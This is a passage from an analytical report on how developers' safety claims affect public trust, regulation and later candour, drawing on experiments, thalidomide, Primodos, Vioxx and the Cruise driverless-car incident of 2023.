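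Dislike of betrayal also differs from ordinary caution about risk. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) asked people in six countries how high the probability of a good outcome would have to be before they accepted a gamble. The outcome was decided either by chance or by another person, who chose whether to honour the participant's trust. People were less willing to take the risk when it depended on a person, even though the payoffs and probabilities were the same.

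*Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment with 888 people in the United States in March 2021. Over a third of participants were averse to betrayal. This aversion reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%, depending on the kind of betrayal, which is large enough to matter for public health.

In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) argued that people who avoid safety products that might betray them are not necessarily making a mistake. Their argument has some merit. Buyers can't check most safety products themselves, so a reputation for punishing betrayal may make manufacturers more careful. But buyers who avoid these products may end up with a more dangerous one.

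Most of this research varied what caused the harm and did not include any statement by the manufacturer. People expect a smoke alarm to protect them because that is its purpose, so they may feel betrayed by a faulty one even if its maker advertised it modestly. A public backlash against a safety product is therefore weak evidence that the developer's claims made matters worse. The 2003 finding is more relevant, but it combines broken duties with broken promises. A developer can have a duty to protect people without having promised anything, so experimenters would need to vary the promise alone to measure its effect.

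### Voluntary measures and support for regulation

A company's assurances may also affect what rules people want. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether an industry can avoid strict rules by taking modest voluntary steps. The experiments involved voters, government officials and activists, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped the researchers reach the activists.

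In an experiment on plastic packaging described by Malhotra (2019), participants first said how strongly they supported a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme and answered the question again. The weak version of the programme had companies use containers with 30% recycled content, and the strong version 70%. The researchers also varied whether half or all of the companies in the industry took part. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the experiments covered six environmental issues in all.

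Voters, activists and officials all became less keen on strict regulation after reading about fairly modest programmes, particularly when every company had joined. The researchers then simulated how often supporters of regulation would outnumber or outweigh its opponents:

| Voluntary programme | Simulated cases in which the pro-regulation side prevailed |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Weak, all companies | 16% |
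| Strong, all companies | 4% |

The weak programme achieved about four-fifths of the strong one's reduction (52 percentage points compared with 64), with less than half the recycled content. Malhotra concludes that greenwashing by a whole industry may be effective, and suggests that people may regard a programme as a real substitute for regulation only if every company takes part. He wants independent bodies to audit such programmes and tell the public what companies are actually doing.

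These percentages come from a simulation of political outcomes and do not measure how far any individual's support fell. A small change in average opinion can greatly change how often each side wins if the two sides are close. Real legislatures also respond to lobbying, party politics and accidents, so a real voluntary programme might have much less influence than the simulation suggests.

The companies in these scenarios kept their promises. The experiments therefore show that modest promises can reduce demand for regulation, but not what happens when a promise turns out to be empty. The researchers also did not test whether people want stricter rules after a voluntary programme fails than they would have wanted without one.

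If the results apply to AI, a weak safety framework adopted by every frontier developer could do more to reduce demand for legislation than a strict one adopted by half of them. Assuming they do is a big assumption, because most people have some idea of what 30% recycled plastic means, but few could judge a promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities. People might be more easily reassured by such a promise, or they might ignore it and judge the companies by their reputation.

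### Inflated expectations of AI products

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested what happens when people use a product whose AI features do not exist. They asked 28 students, nearly all from technical subjects, to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did this three times. Once, the mouse was just a mouse. Another time, the researchers said that a machine-learning system was correcting jerky movements, and showed a fake connection to an AI model. In the remaining round, the student rested a hand on a fake sensor that supposedly used heart rate and sweat to improve the cursor's movement.

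Before each round, the students predicted how well they would do compared with the other versions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average prediction was 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each of the two supposed AI versions. Their actual performance hardly changed. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was between 5.5 and 5.6 bits per second in all three rounds, and the students missed between 8% and 9% of the targets. Their ratings of the task's difficulty and the mouse's usability did not differ reliably, although the average usability score was about ten points lower (out of 100) with the fake sensor.

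In interviews afterwards, most of the students said they had noticed some support from the AI, and several described the first fake version as smoother or faster. None suspected that the researchers had deceived them, even when asked directly. So using the product did not expose the false claim, although the students could compare it with a plain mouse. Ordinary users would find it much harder to expose a false safety claim, because serious accidents are rare.

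The word "AI" does not always help the seller, however. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which people judged the same system to be more complex and competent when it was labeled "AI", but in some settings also less fair and less trustworthy. In another experiment, calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed people's impressions of it but did not make them more likely to follow its advice. A claim can raise expectations without making people rely on the product more, and a failure would then disappoint them but do less harm.

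The mouse never failed in a way that hurt anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether inflated expectations make people angrier after a harmful failure. To test this, researchers could tell one group that a company had proved its driverless cars safer than human drivers, and another that the early results were good but covered too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Everyone would then read about the same fatal crash, but half of each group would learn that the company itself had reported a fault in the car, and the other half that a journalist had uncovered it. The researchers could then measure the extra damage from the claim and how much credit the company got for coming forward. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the vaccine experiment, they would need about 136 people in each group they compared. To detect an effect half that size, they would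 need about 540 per group.

Testing whether safety claims make developers less candid would require participants to play the company instead of the public. Some would first vouch for a product in front of others, while the rest would not. All would then receive the same unfavourable test result and decide whether to report it. They would earn real money based on sales and on whether anyone discovered a result they had withheld.

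## Medicines: from thalidomide to compulsory proof

In 1937 Massengill, an American drug company, started selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that worked against streptococcal infections. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and checked the taste and colour but not the toxicity. At least 107 people died. The FDA could pursue Massengill only for a labelling offence, over its use of the word "elixir" (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022, *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*).

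In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. When the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster happened, the drug had been on sale for only a few weeks, and its maker, Massengill, had run no long campaign about its safety. Any excessive public optimism came partly from newspaper reports of other sulfa drugs' successes, including the recovery of President Roosevelt's son. A disaster can bring much stricter rules even when the developer has promised very little.

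Companies also kept quiet about faults even when they had no bold claim to defend. In December 1940, analysts at Winthrop, another American company, confirmed that a batch of its sulfathiazole contained a barbiturate. Winthrop did not alert the FDA, and about 120,000 contaminated tablets were in circulation. The head of the FDA's Boston office found out the following March, after three girls who had taken the drug went into comas. The chairman of Winthrop's parent company said it had misjudged how serious the problem was and had not tried to hide it.

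### The evidence behind "completely safe"

With thalidomide, the safety claim came first and lasted for years. Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company, developed the drug in 1954 and launched it in October 1957 as Contergan, a sedative sold without a prescription. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, describes the main animal experiment, which Grünenthal's scientists published in 1956. They put eight mice in a cage hanging from a spring. Whenever the mice moved, the cage dipped a wire into acid and produced hydrogen, so less hydrogen meant less movement. The scientists counted a halving of activity as sleep without checking whether any of the mice were asleep.

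They also looked for a lethal dose and could not find one. Even 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill half the mice, while 600 was enough for Doriden, a competing sleeping pill, and 300 for the barbiturate Luminal. This was good evidence that mice could not easily overdose on thalidomide, but not that the drug was safe in long-term use or pregnancy. Trials on people began in 1955, but they were too short to detect effects that developed slowly, and nobody searched thoroughly for side effects.

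The advertising went much further. De Jesus, Santana and Leite (2020) report in *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* that Grünenthal's leaflets were already recommending the drug to pregnant women in 1956. The company later sent circulars to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists, backed by a study of nursing mothers that included no pregnant women. Distillers Company (Biochemicals), an offshoot of a drinks company, began selling the drug in Britain on 14 April 1958 as "completely safe". One of its advertisements that year was titled *Safe sedation*.

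These claims were premature whether or not the drug turned out to be dangerous, because nobody had the evidence for them. According to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, Grünenthal has said its testing met the standards of the time. That may be a fair defence of the testing, since few companies then tested drugs on pregnant animals, but it doesn't justify the advertising. Grünenthal could have followed those standards and still told doctors it had not studied the drug in pregnancy.

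More testing might not have prevented the thalidomide disaster. The drug harms rabbit embryos much as it harms human ones, but mice are far less sensitive to it, so a careful company that tested it on pregnant mice could easily have got a reassuring result.

### How the companies answered the first warnings

Nerve damage gave Grünenthal its first serious reason to correct the claim. On 14 April 1960 Heinrich Mückter, one of the scientists behind the 1956 experiment, wrote in an internal document that reports of side effects were increasing and that some doctors and pharmacists wanted the drug put on prescription. He said the company must do everything to avoid this, because a substantial part of its turnover came from over-the-counter sales. Contergan then brought in almost half of Grünenthal's revenue. The company applied for prescription status about a year later.

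In December 1960 the British doctor Leslie Florence described the symptoms in a letter to the British Medical Journal. Patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years had tingling in their feet and then their hands, cold extremities, night cramps and sometimes unsteadiness. These patients improved after stopping the drug, but many other patients did not. When Grünenthal's executives later went on trial, Time reported that about 5,000 adults were believed to have permanent injuries. The prosecution accused the company of lying to doctors, suppressing reports and paying for favourable ones. According to The Sydney Morning Herald, the nine defendants denied the accusations and said they had responded promptly to the nerve damage.

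Much of the detail about Distillers comes from a draft Sunday Times article, summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of The Sunday Times v. The United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper said that Distillers had decided to sell thalidomide before doing any independent tests, and that a British researcher had asked for more tests in January 1958, after finding that the drug suppressed the thyroid. At the end of 1959 the company's pharmacologist found that the liquid form was highly poisonous. Distillers never published his report, and it started selling the liquid in July 1961. The company continued to stress safety in its advertisements after the reports of nerve damage. Distillers always denied negligence.

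Birth defects took longer to recognise, because the damage appeared months after the mother took the drug. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, noticed severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken it. In Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz interviewed affected families, and on 15 November he telephoned Mückter, who was reluctant to admit that he knew of any reports of harm. Ruthenberg says Mückter was lying. A newspaper published Lenz's suspicions on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew Contergan the next day. By then over 19 months had passed since Mückter's memo about side effects. If the company had withdrawn the drug in 1960 because of nerve damage, it would have prevented most of the birth defects, even though it did not yet know about them.

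Distillers stopped selling thalidomide to the public soon after Grünenthal did, but kept supplying hospitals until December 1962. In January 1962 the company's managing director wrote in The Lancet that the lack of data made harmful effects particularly hard to establish. In Sweden, doctors and patients did not connect the news about Contergan with the local brands. Altogether, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

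### How much the claim explains

Commercial interest alone explains Mückter's memo, since he gave lost sales as his reason. Astra, which sold the drug in Sweden, was also very reluctant to withdraw it, although it had always been prescription-only there and Astra had no over-the-counter sales to protect. In Australia, according to a lawyer for the victims quoted by BioEdge, Distillers executives kept promoting the drug to maternity hospitals while discussing how the bad news would hurt sales. His account is naturally one-sided.

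But Grünenthal could sell so much Contergan without a prescription because people thought it was harmless, and a single public admission of nerve damage would have undermined that belief. A company whose main selling point is safety cannot easily correct a safety claim without losing sales, so the motives of defending the claim and protecting sales can't be separated in the historical record.

Distillers also relied on the German company's overconfident assurances instead of doing its own tests. Doctors gave the drug to pregnant women because the companies had told them it was suitable, which greatly increased the harm.

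There is less evidence that the earlier claim itself made the companies afraid to be honest. The best evidence is an affidavit for the Australian victims, reported by Medical Xpress (2012). It alleged that Grünenthal's in-house lawyers repeatedly warned the company in 1961 that it had failed to caution doctors and consumers and was at "great risk in legal proceedings". Executives who received that advice would have known that a full correction could help people sue them. The affidavit also alleged that Grünenthal withheld information from the FDA. However, these are a litigant's allegations, and they don't show that the executives kept quiet because they feared contradicting the old claim.

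The courts did not resolve the matter. According to History News Network's *Documents raise fresh questions about thalidomide criminal trial*, the German trial ended without a verdict in December 1970. In Britain, Distillers settled with the families, who each had to drop their allegation of negligence to get 40% of the damages they might have won.

The British settlement shows how much public anger can cost a company. In September 1972 Distillers was planning a trust fund of £3.25 million for the remaining children. The Sunday Times called the offer grotesquely small, Parliament debated it and campaigners threatened to boycott the company's other products. By January 1973 Distillers was offering £20 million. During those months a court order stopped the Sunday Times from publishing its article about how Distillers had tested and marketed the drug, although the Daily Mail printed many of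 the same facts in December. People were angry mainly about the children's injuries and the company's meanness, and it is unclear how much the words "completely safe" added to that anger.

### Frances Kelsey and the law of 1962

Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the 1938 Act, it could begin selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the physician and pharmacologist who reviewed the application, found the evidence inadequate. She was concerned that the drug affected people differently from animals, and later about nerve damage and possible effects in pregnancy. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the company had to submit more information and the 60 days started again. Richardson-Merrell complained repeatedly and withdrew the application in March 1962.

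Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but the 1938 Act had put the burden of proof on the company, so she could refuse approval because the evidence did not support its safety claim. In West Germany, companies could test drugs on people without applying first. The 1938 Act, which protected most Americans from thalidomide, was a response to an earlier disaster in which safety claims had played little part.

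The lack of FDA approval did not protect all Americans from thalidomide. Companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for research if they labelled the drugs as experimental, and doctors could test them on patients without telling the patients. Ray Nulsen, an obstetrician in Ohio, gave thalidomide to pregnant women and delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had malformations typical of the drug. He also put his name to an article about thalidomide that Richardson-Merrell's medical director had written.

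Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill before Congress when the news from Europe broke. Mikami (2017) explains in *Orphans in the Market* that Kefauver mainly wanted lower drug prices and more control over the industry, and that he lacked the votes. After thalidomide, Congress removed most of the bill's provisions on price competition, added more on safety and effectiveness, and passed it as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962.

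Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and get FDA approval before selling it. New FDA rules also required companies to notify the agency before starting human trials. The trial rules addressed a problem that thalidomide had exposed, but the requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Congress used the scandal to pass reforms that Kefauver had wanted for other reasons.

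The new rules had drawbacks. When the FDA asked companies to register the drugs they were already testing, the companies withdrew a quarter of those drugs. One medical researcher guessed that most had been low commercial priorities but that some would have been for rare diseases. During the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag", in which useful medicines reached American patients later than patients elsewhere.

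Strict regulation came first in the United States, which had far fewer victims but already had an agency with the power to refuse drugs and a bill waiting in Congress. West Germany's new drug law did not take effect until 1978, even though Grünenthal had made its original claims there and thousands of children had been harmed. Britain set up a committee in 1963, but it had no legal powers and depended on companies to cooperate, and licensing did not become compulsory until 1971. Broken promises alone therefore do not explain when each country adopted strict regulation.

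Patients also changed their behaviour less than might be expected. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021) write in *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* that the disaster damaged Germans' faith in doctors and drug safety. Yet 75% of women in a large German study took medicines in the first three months of pregnancy, and a 1974 British report found that 82% of pregnant women took prescription drugs. This resembles the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which people lost more trust in the speaker than in the product.

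### Duogynon and Primodos: doubt without proof

It is still uncertain whether Duogynon, a drug that doctors used to test for pregnancy, harmed anyone. This makes it useful for studying how companies respond to possible rather than proven harm. Schering, a West Berlin company, launched it in 1950 and sold it in Britain as Primodos. It contained hormones that would make a woman bleed if she was not pregnant. In 1967 Isabel Gal, a British paediatrician, reported that such tests might be causing spina bifida, a serious defect of the spine. By then laboratories could test a woman's urine instead, which involved no risk to a foetus.

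Schering's archives show that the company decided to respond only to pressure from health authorities and to ignore "any scientific evidence". Directors of its British subsidiary said it had a "moral duty" to withdraw Primodos until somebody proved it safe, but managers in Berlin called their own clinical results "anything but alarming". In 1973 Schering announced in an internal newsletter, without mentioning any risk, that it had stopped marketing the tablets as a pregnancy test. Later in the decade its head of clinical research insisted on keeping the drug on the German market to protect the reputation of products with similar ingredients.

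The most important of these was Anovlar, a contraceptive pill containing the same two hormones as the pregnancy test. A warning about the test would have cast doubt on the pill, so Schering had far more to lose than its sales of pregnancy tests. Anovlar's existing reputation for safety clearly affected how the company responded to bad news, and so did commercial interest, since that reputation was worth a great deal of money.

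British officials, who had no product to sell, were cautious about warning the public for much the same reason. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) examined the conduct of William Inman, the official mainly responsible for the decision. In 1967 he privately agreed that hormone pregnancy tests were "not essential", but he doubted Gal's methods and feared that women would panic and stop taking the pill. His suspicions that the pill caused blood clots leaked in 1969, and the angry reaction from doctors probably made him more reluctant to publicise doubts about Primodos.

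The regulator warned doctors in 1975, eight years after Gal's report and only after the Sunday Times had taken up the story. By then, Inman and his colleagues had compared 149 mothers of babies with abnormalities to 149 mothers of healthy babies. In the first group, 23 had used a hormone test, against eight in the second. Inman later attributed the difference to a family history of abnormalities, but in his team's full study, published in 1977, the difference remained significant after mothers with such a history were excluded.

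Other countries acted much earlier on the same uncertain evidence:

| Country | First official action against use as a pregnancy test | Left the market |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1970 | 1973 |
| Sweden | 1972 | 1978 |
| Britain | 1975 | 1978 |
| West Germany | 1978 | 1981 |

Norway allowed new drugs only if they met a medical need better than existing ones, so its regulators had to decide only whether anyone needed Duogynon, not whether it was dangerous. In Britain, the 1971 licensing rules let older drugs stay on the market without a fresh review, and the health minister Roland Moyle said his department would have needed evidence of danger to remove one. In West Germany, the court in the thalidomide trial stated in 1970 that companies must withdraw a drug if there was doubt about whether it caused birth defects, without waiting for final proof, but Schering sold Duogynon for another decade.

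In 1978 Moyle used early results from a German study of nearly 15,000 women to reject calls for a public inquiry. He called it the most comprehensive investigation ever done. But the analysis left out 59% of the pregnancies, many of them involving a hormone test, and doctors had started monitoring 30% only after the twelfth week. In their final analysis, published in 1983, the researchers said their results might be consistent with earlier findings of harm and supported the consensus against using the drug in pregnancy.

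The dispute continues. In 2017 an expert group advising the British government concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link (Parallel Parliament, *Primodos*). An official safety review in 2020 also found causation unproven, but concluded that the regulator should have withdrawn the tests after the first warnings in 1967 (All-Party Parliamentary Group on Hormone Pregnancy Tests, 2024). The government and manufacturers relied on the 2017 findings to have a compensation claim struck out in 2023. In a parliamentary debate in February 2026, a speaker said that some of those affected were dying without acknowledgement (Parallel Parliament, *Hughes Report*, 2026).

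### Vioxx under compulsory proof

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, over 60 years after the United States began requiring companies to prove that their drugs were safe. Its manufacturer, Merck, had run controlled trials and sold the drug as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients confirmed this advantage, but several times as many patients had heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older drug. Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an internal email that the heart problems were "clearly there".

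Merck publicly suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks. Even aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents fewer than half. Nevertheless, in May 2001 Merck announced in a press release that it had confirmed Vioxx's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". Nobody had shown the naproxen theory to be true, so this claim was premature even if Merck believed the theory. The FDA objected to the press release in a warning letter that September, and in 2002 Merck added the trial results and a precaution to the label.

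Merck then found the decisive evidence itself, in a placebo-controlled trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on placebo. Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, within days of learning this. It had publicly defended the drug for years, but it disclosed the bad news promptly once the evidence was unambiguous. The earlier claim seems to have mattered most while the evidence was still open to interpretation and Merck could choose the explanation that suited it.

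Vioxx patients obtained many of Merck's internal documents through lawsuits. Coca and colleagues describe a Wall Street Journal report on emails suggesting that some executives had known of the risk. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and agreed to pay $950 million. Part of that payment settled allegations that its sales representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety.

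Even if the whole $950 million had been for false statements, it would have been only about 16% of the two settlements combined. But the claims accounted for more of Merck's costs than that, because the patients' lawsuits also depended on what Merck had told them and their doctors. If Merck had warned patients and doctors clearly, fewer people would have taken the drug, and those who did would have had weaker cases.

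Critics also blamed the FDA for being slow to warn the public. In 2005 it proposed a website, Drug Watch, that would publish possible risks before the agency knew whether they were real. Scott Lassman, a lawyer for the American drug industry's trade association, objected in *Transparency and Innuendo* (2006) that if the FDA announced it was investigating reports of kidney failure, for example, frightened patients might stop taking a safe and effective drug. Inman had used a similar argument about the pill. Early warnings can do harm, but in both cases the people making this argument also stood to gain from silence, either by protecting sales or by avoiding trouble.

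Lassman thought the industry was already becoming more open. Its trade association had promised in 2002 to communicate the results of trials of marketed drugs, whether or not they were favourable. In October 2004 it opened a public database, which covered more than 250 drugs by May 2006. Members of Congress had introduced bills in 2004 to make trial registration compulsory, so the database may have been partly an attempt by the industry to pre-empt regulation, although the original promise came before Vioxx was withdrawn.

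If so, it did not work for long. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to register many trials and publish their results. It also let the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on sale, and order label changes that it previously had to negotiate, as it had with Merck.

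## Automated vehicles: Cruise and Tesla

Unlike drug companies, American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. Driverless taxis in California also need permits from two state agencies. Neither agency made Cruise prove that its cars were safer than human drivers, yet Cruise told the public in 2023 that they were.

### What Cruise claimed

Cruise compared its first million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco, with the record of human ride-hail drivers in the same city. Two university research institutes had helped it collect 5.6 million miles of data on those drivers. Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions overall, 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

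This was a better benchmark than the national average, which leaves out many minor crashes and includes a lot of quiet rural roads. The overall figure also rested on a reasonable number of collisions. Cruise's cars had 36, so if the company counted all of them, human drivers would have had about 78. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could have been from about 36% to 68%, which would still be a clear improvement. The other two figures depended more on Cruise's judgement of who had contributed most to each collision and which ones could have hurt somebody. Only one collision caused a reported injury, far too few for a comparison.

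Cruise had much less evidence about deaths. It cited a RAND estimate that cars 10% safer than human drivers could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, and said it appeared to be "on track to far exceed" that benefit. Prashanthi Raman, its vice president for government affairs, told Fortune (2023) that its cars had driven over a million miles without a death or life-threatening injury. A million miles is far too few to show anything about deaths, so the claim about saving lives was premature. Cruise did admit near the end of its announcement that its record was still gaining statistical power.

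In July 2023, Cruise bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers" (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*).

### The vote to expand

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, voted 3–1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Until then Cruise could charge for them only in parts of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The same day, Waymo also got permission to charge, under CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). Both companies could already carry passengers for free throughout the city, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), so the vote affected their income more than it affected where their cars could go.

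The city had objected. Between late May and the end of 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and run over a fire hose. Mission Local (2023) reported that police and fire representatives thought the cars were "not ready for prime time". The commissioner who voted no wanted a three-month delay so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars away from emergencies.

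Cruise's claim to be safer than humans seems to have had little direct influence on the vote. The commission wrote in *Resolution TL-19145* (CPUC, 2023) that Cruise had a good safety record, but its rules required only a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers. They set no minimum standard for past performance and left the cars' technical safety to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The commission had adopted those rules in 2020, so the 2023 claims can't have softened them. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour and had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, said in a statement released by the CPUC (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to judge driverless cars against human drivers.

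The rules put the burden of proof on the critics. San Francisco calculated that Cruise's cars had a much higher rate of injury crashes than the average human driver. The commission rejected this analysis, partly because it covered only about 790,000 miles and compared the city with the whole country. Cruise had used a better benchmark for its own claim, but its data covered hardly more miles. The commission never had to decide whether that mileage was enough, because Cruise could get its permit without proving anything about its crash rate. By contrast, Frances Kelsey had been able to hold up thalidomide's approval because the law required the company to supply the evidence.

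### The crash and what officials learned

On the night of 2 October, a Nissan driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

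Much of what is known about the next few days comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected over 205,000 documents. They did not interview any of the officials who had met with Cruise, and they did not examine whether the cars were safe. Cruise (2024) published their findings.

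At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company's meetings with officials later that day. Cruise planned to show the officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | What they received later |
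|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | Nothing more, and the office did not ask |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | The video cut out before the car moved again, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video that afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise staff remembered playing the full video, but officials remembered it ending at the first stop; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video on 13 October |
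| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video worked, officials asked about the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it | – |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned without mentioning the dragging; its employee said he had offered to show the video, which the official denied | Full video on 19 October |

A bad internet connection probably doesn't explain all of Cruise's silence about the dragging. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement, when the dragging happened, the "biggest issue", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. Nobody raised it when the video failed. NHTSA also requires written crash reports to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports. The paralegal who drafted them said he hadn't known about the dragging when he wrote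 the first one, which senior lawyers reviewed. Cruise included it in the 30-day report, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

Cruise was even less open with journalists. It published its first statement before its managers knew about the dragging. The next morning, senior leaders discussed correcting the statement but decided not to. Communications staff kept telling reporters for hours that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Forbes revealed the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician told its reporter about it.

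The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), it said it had learned of the second movement only from another government agency. It suspended the taxi service on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added two more grounds for suspending the company's driverless testing.

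### Did the earlier claims make Cruise less candid?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting the first news reports, which blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. The lawyers also blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that employees had set out to deceive officials. Some of Cruise's behaviour supports that finding. It sent NHTSA the video within hours and played it repeatedly to the police, which a company trying to hide the dragging from the government would hardly have done.

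There are also reasons for doubt. Cruise paid for the investigation, and the lawyers heard only its side of the disputed meetings. They recorded second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

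None of this shows that the claims made earlier in 2023 caused the silence. The clearest sign that an earlier statement discouraged a correction involves the press statement Cruise had issued a few hours before. One employee told the lawyers that the leaders kept it because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". This is the same deterrent to correction as in the theory section's worked example, but it arose within hours. If Cruise was reluctant to edit a short press statement, it may have been even more reluctant to weaken the safety claims on which it was building its business, though this is only an inference.

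The leaders' belief in their safety record also influenced their decision to keep the cars on the road. On 3 October engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. But the cars had been in very few collisions with pedestrians, so five million miles of mostly uneventful driving was weak evidence of how they would respond with a person trapped underneath.

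Cruise had plenty of other reasons to keep quiet. It had a meeting with the head of the DMV scheduled for 3 October to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. The early news reports were wrong, and most companies would have wanted to correct them. Cruise had just advertised that humans were terrible drivers, which perhaps gave it an extra reason to emphasise that a human had started the accident, but the lawyers found no document in which anyone made that connection.

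### Penalties and closure

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum under its rules. This was $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge had asked why it should not pay the full amount. NHTSA imposed a further $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. With the criminal fine, the penalties came to about $2.1 million. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, roughly four times as much.

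Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driving nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles and cut about a quarter of its staff. When it released the Quinn Emanuel report, it accepted the criticisms and announced that nine people had left over Cruise's response, in addition to Vogt and two other senior executives. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

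No one can say how much of this Cruise could have avoided by being candid. The DMV listed the car's behaviour as a separate ground for suspension, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had explained the dragging at once.

California still allowed driverless cars after the crash. Companies reported over two million driverless miles to the CPUC in the three months to May 2024, and the total was still rising. In November the CPUC (2024) began requiring detailed reports on each incident and notice of any collision within a day. But it had started work on these rules in May 2023, more than four months before the crash, so Cruise's conduct can't have been the original reason for them.

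### Waymo in the same city

Waymo had made similar claims but kept its permits. Michigan Public (2023) reported that both Waymo and Cruise said their cars were safer than human drivers and pointed to millions of miles without a death. According to Newsio (2023), each had driven about 4 million driverless miles by September 2023, so Waymo had no more basis than Cruise for a claim about deaths.

Waymo's evidence is now much stronger because its published comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million miles. The company does this analysis itself, but outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports it must file with NHTSA. Most of this evidence did not exist in 2023, when the two companies were making much the same claims.

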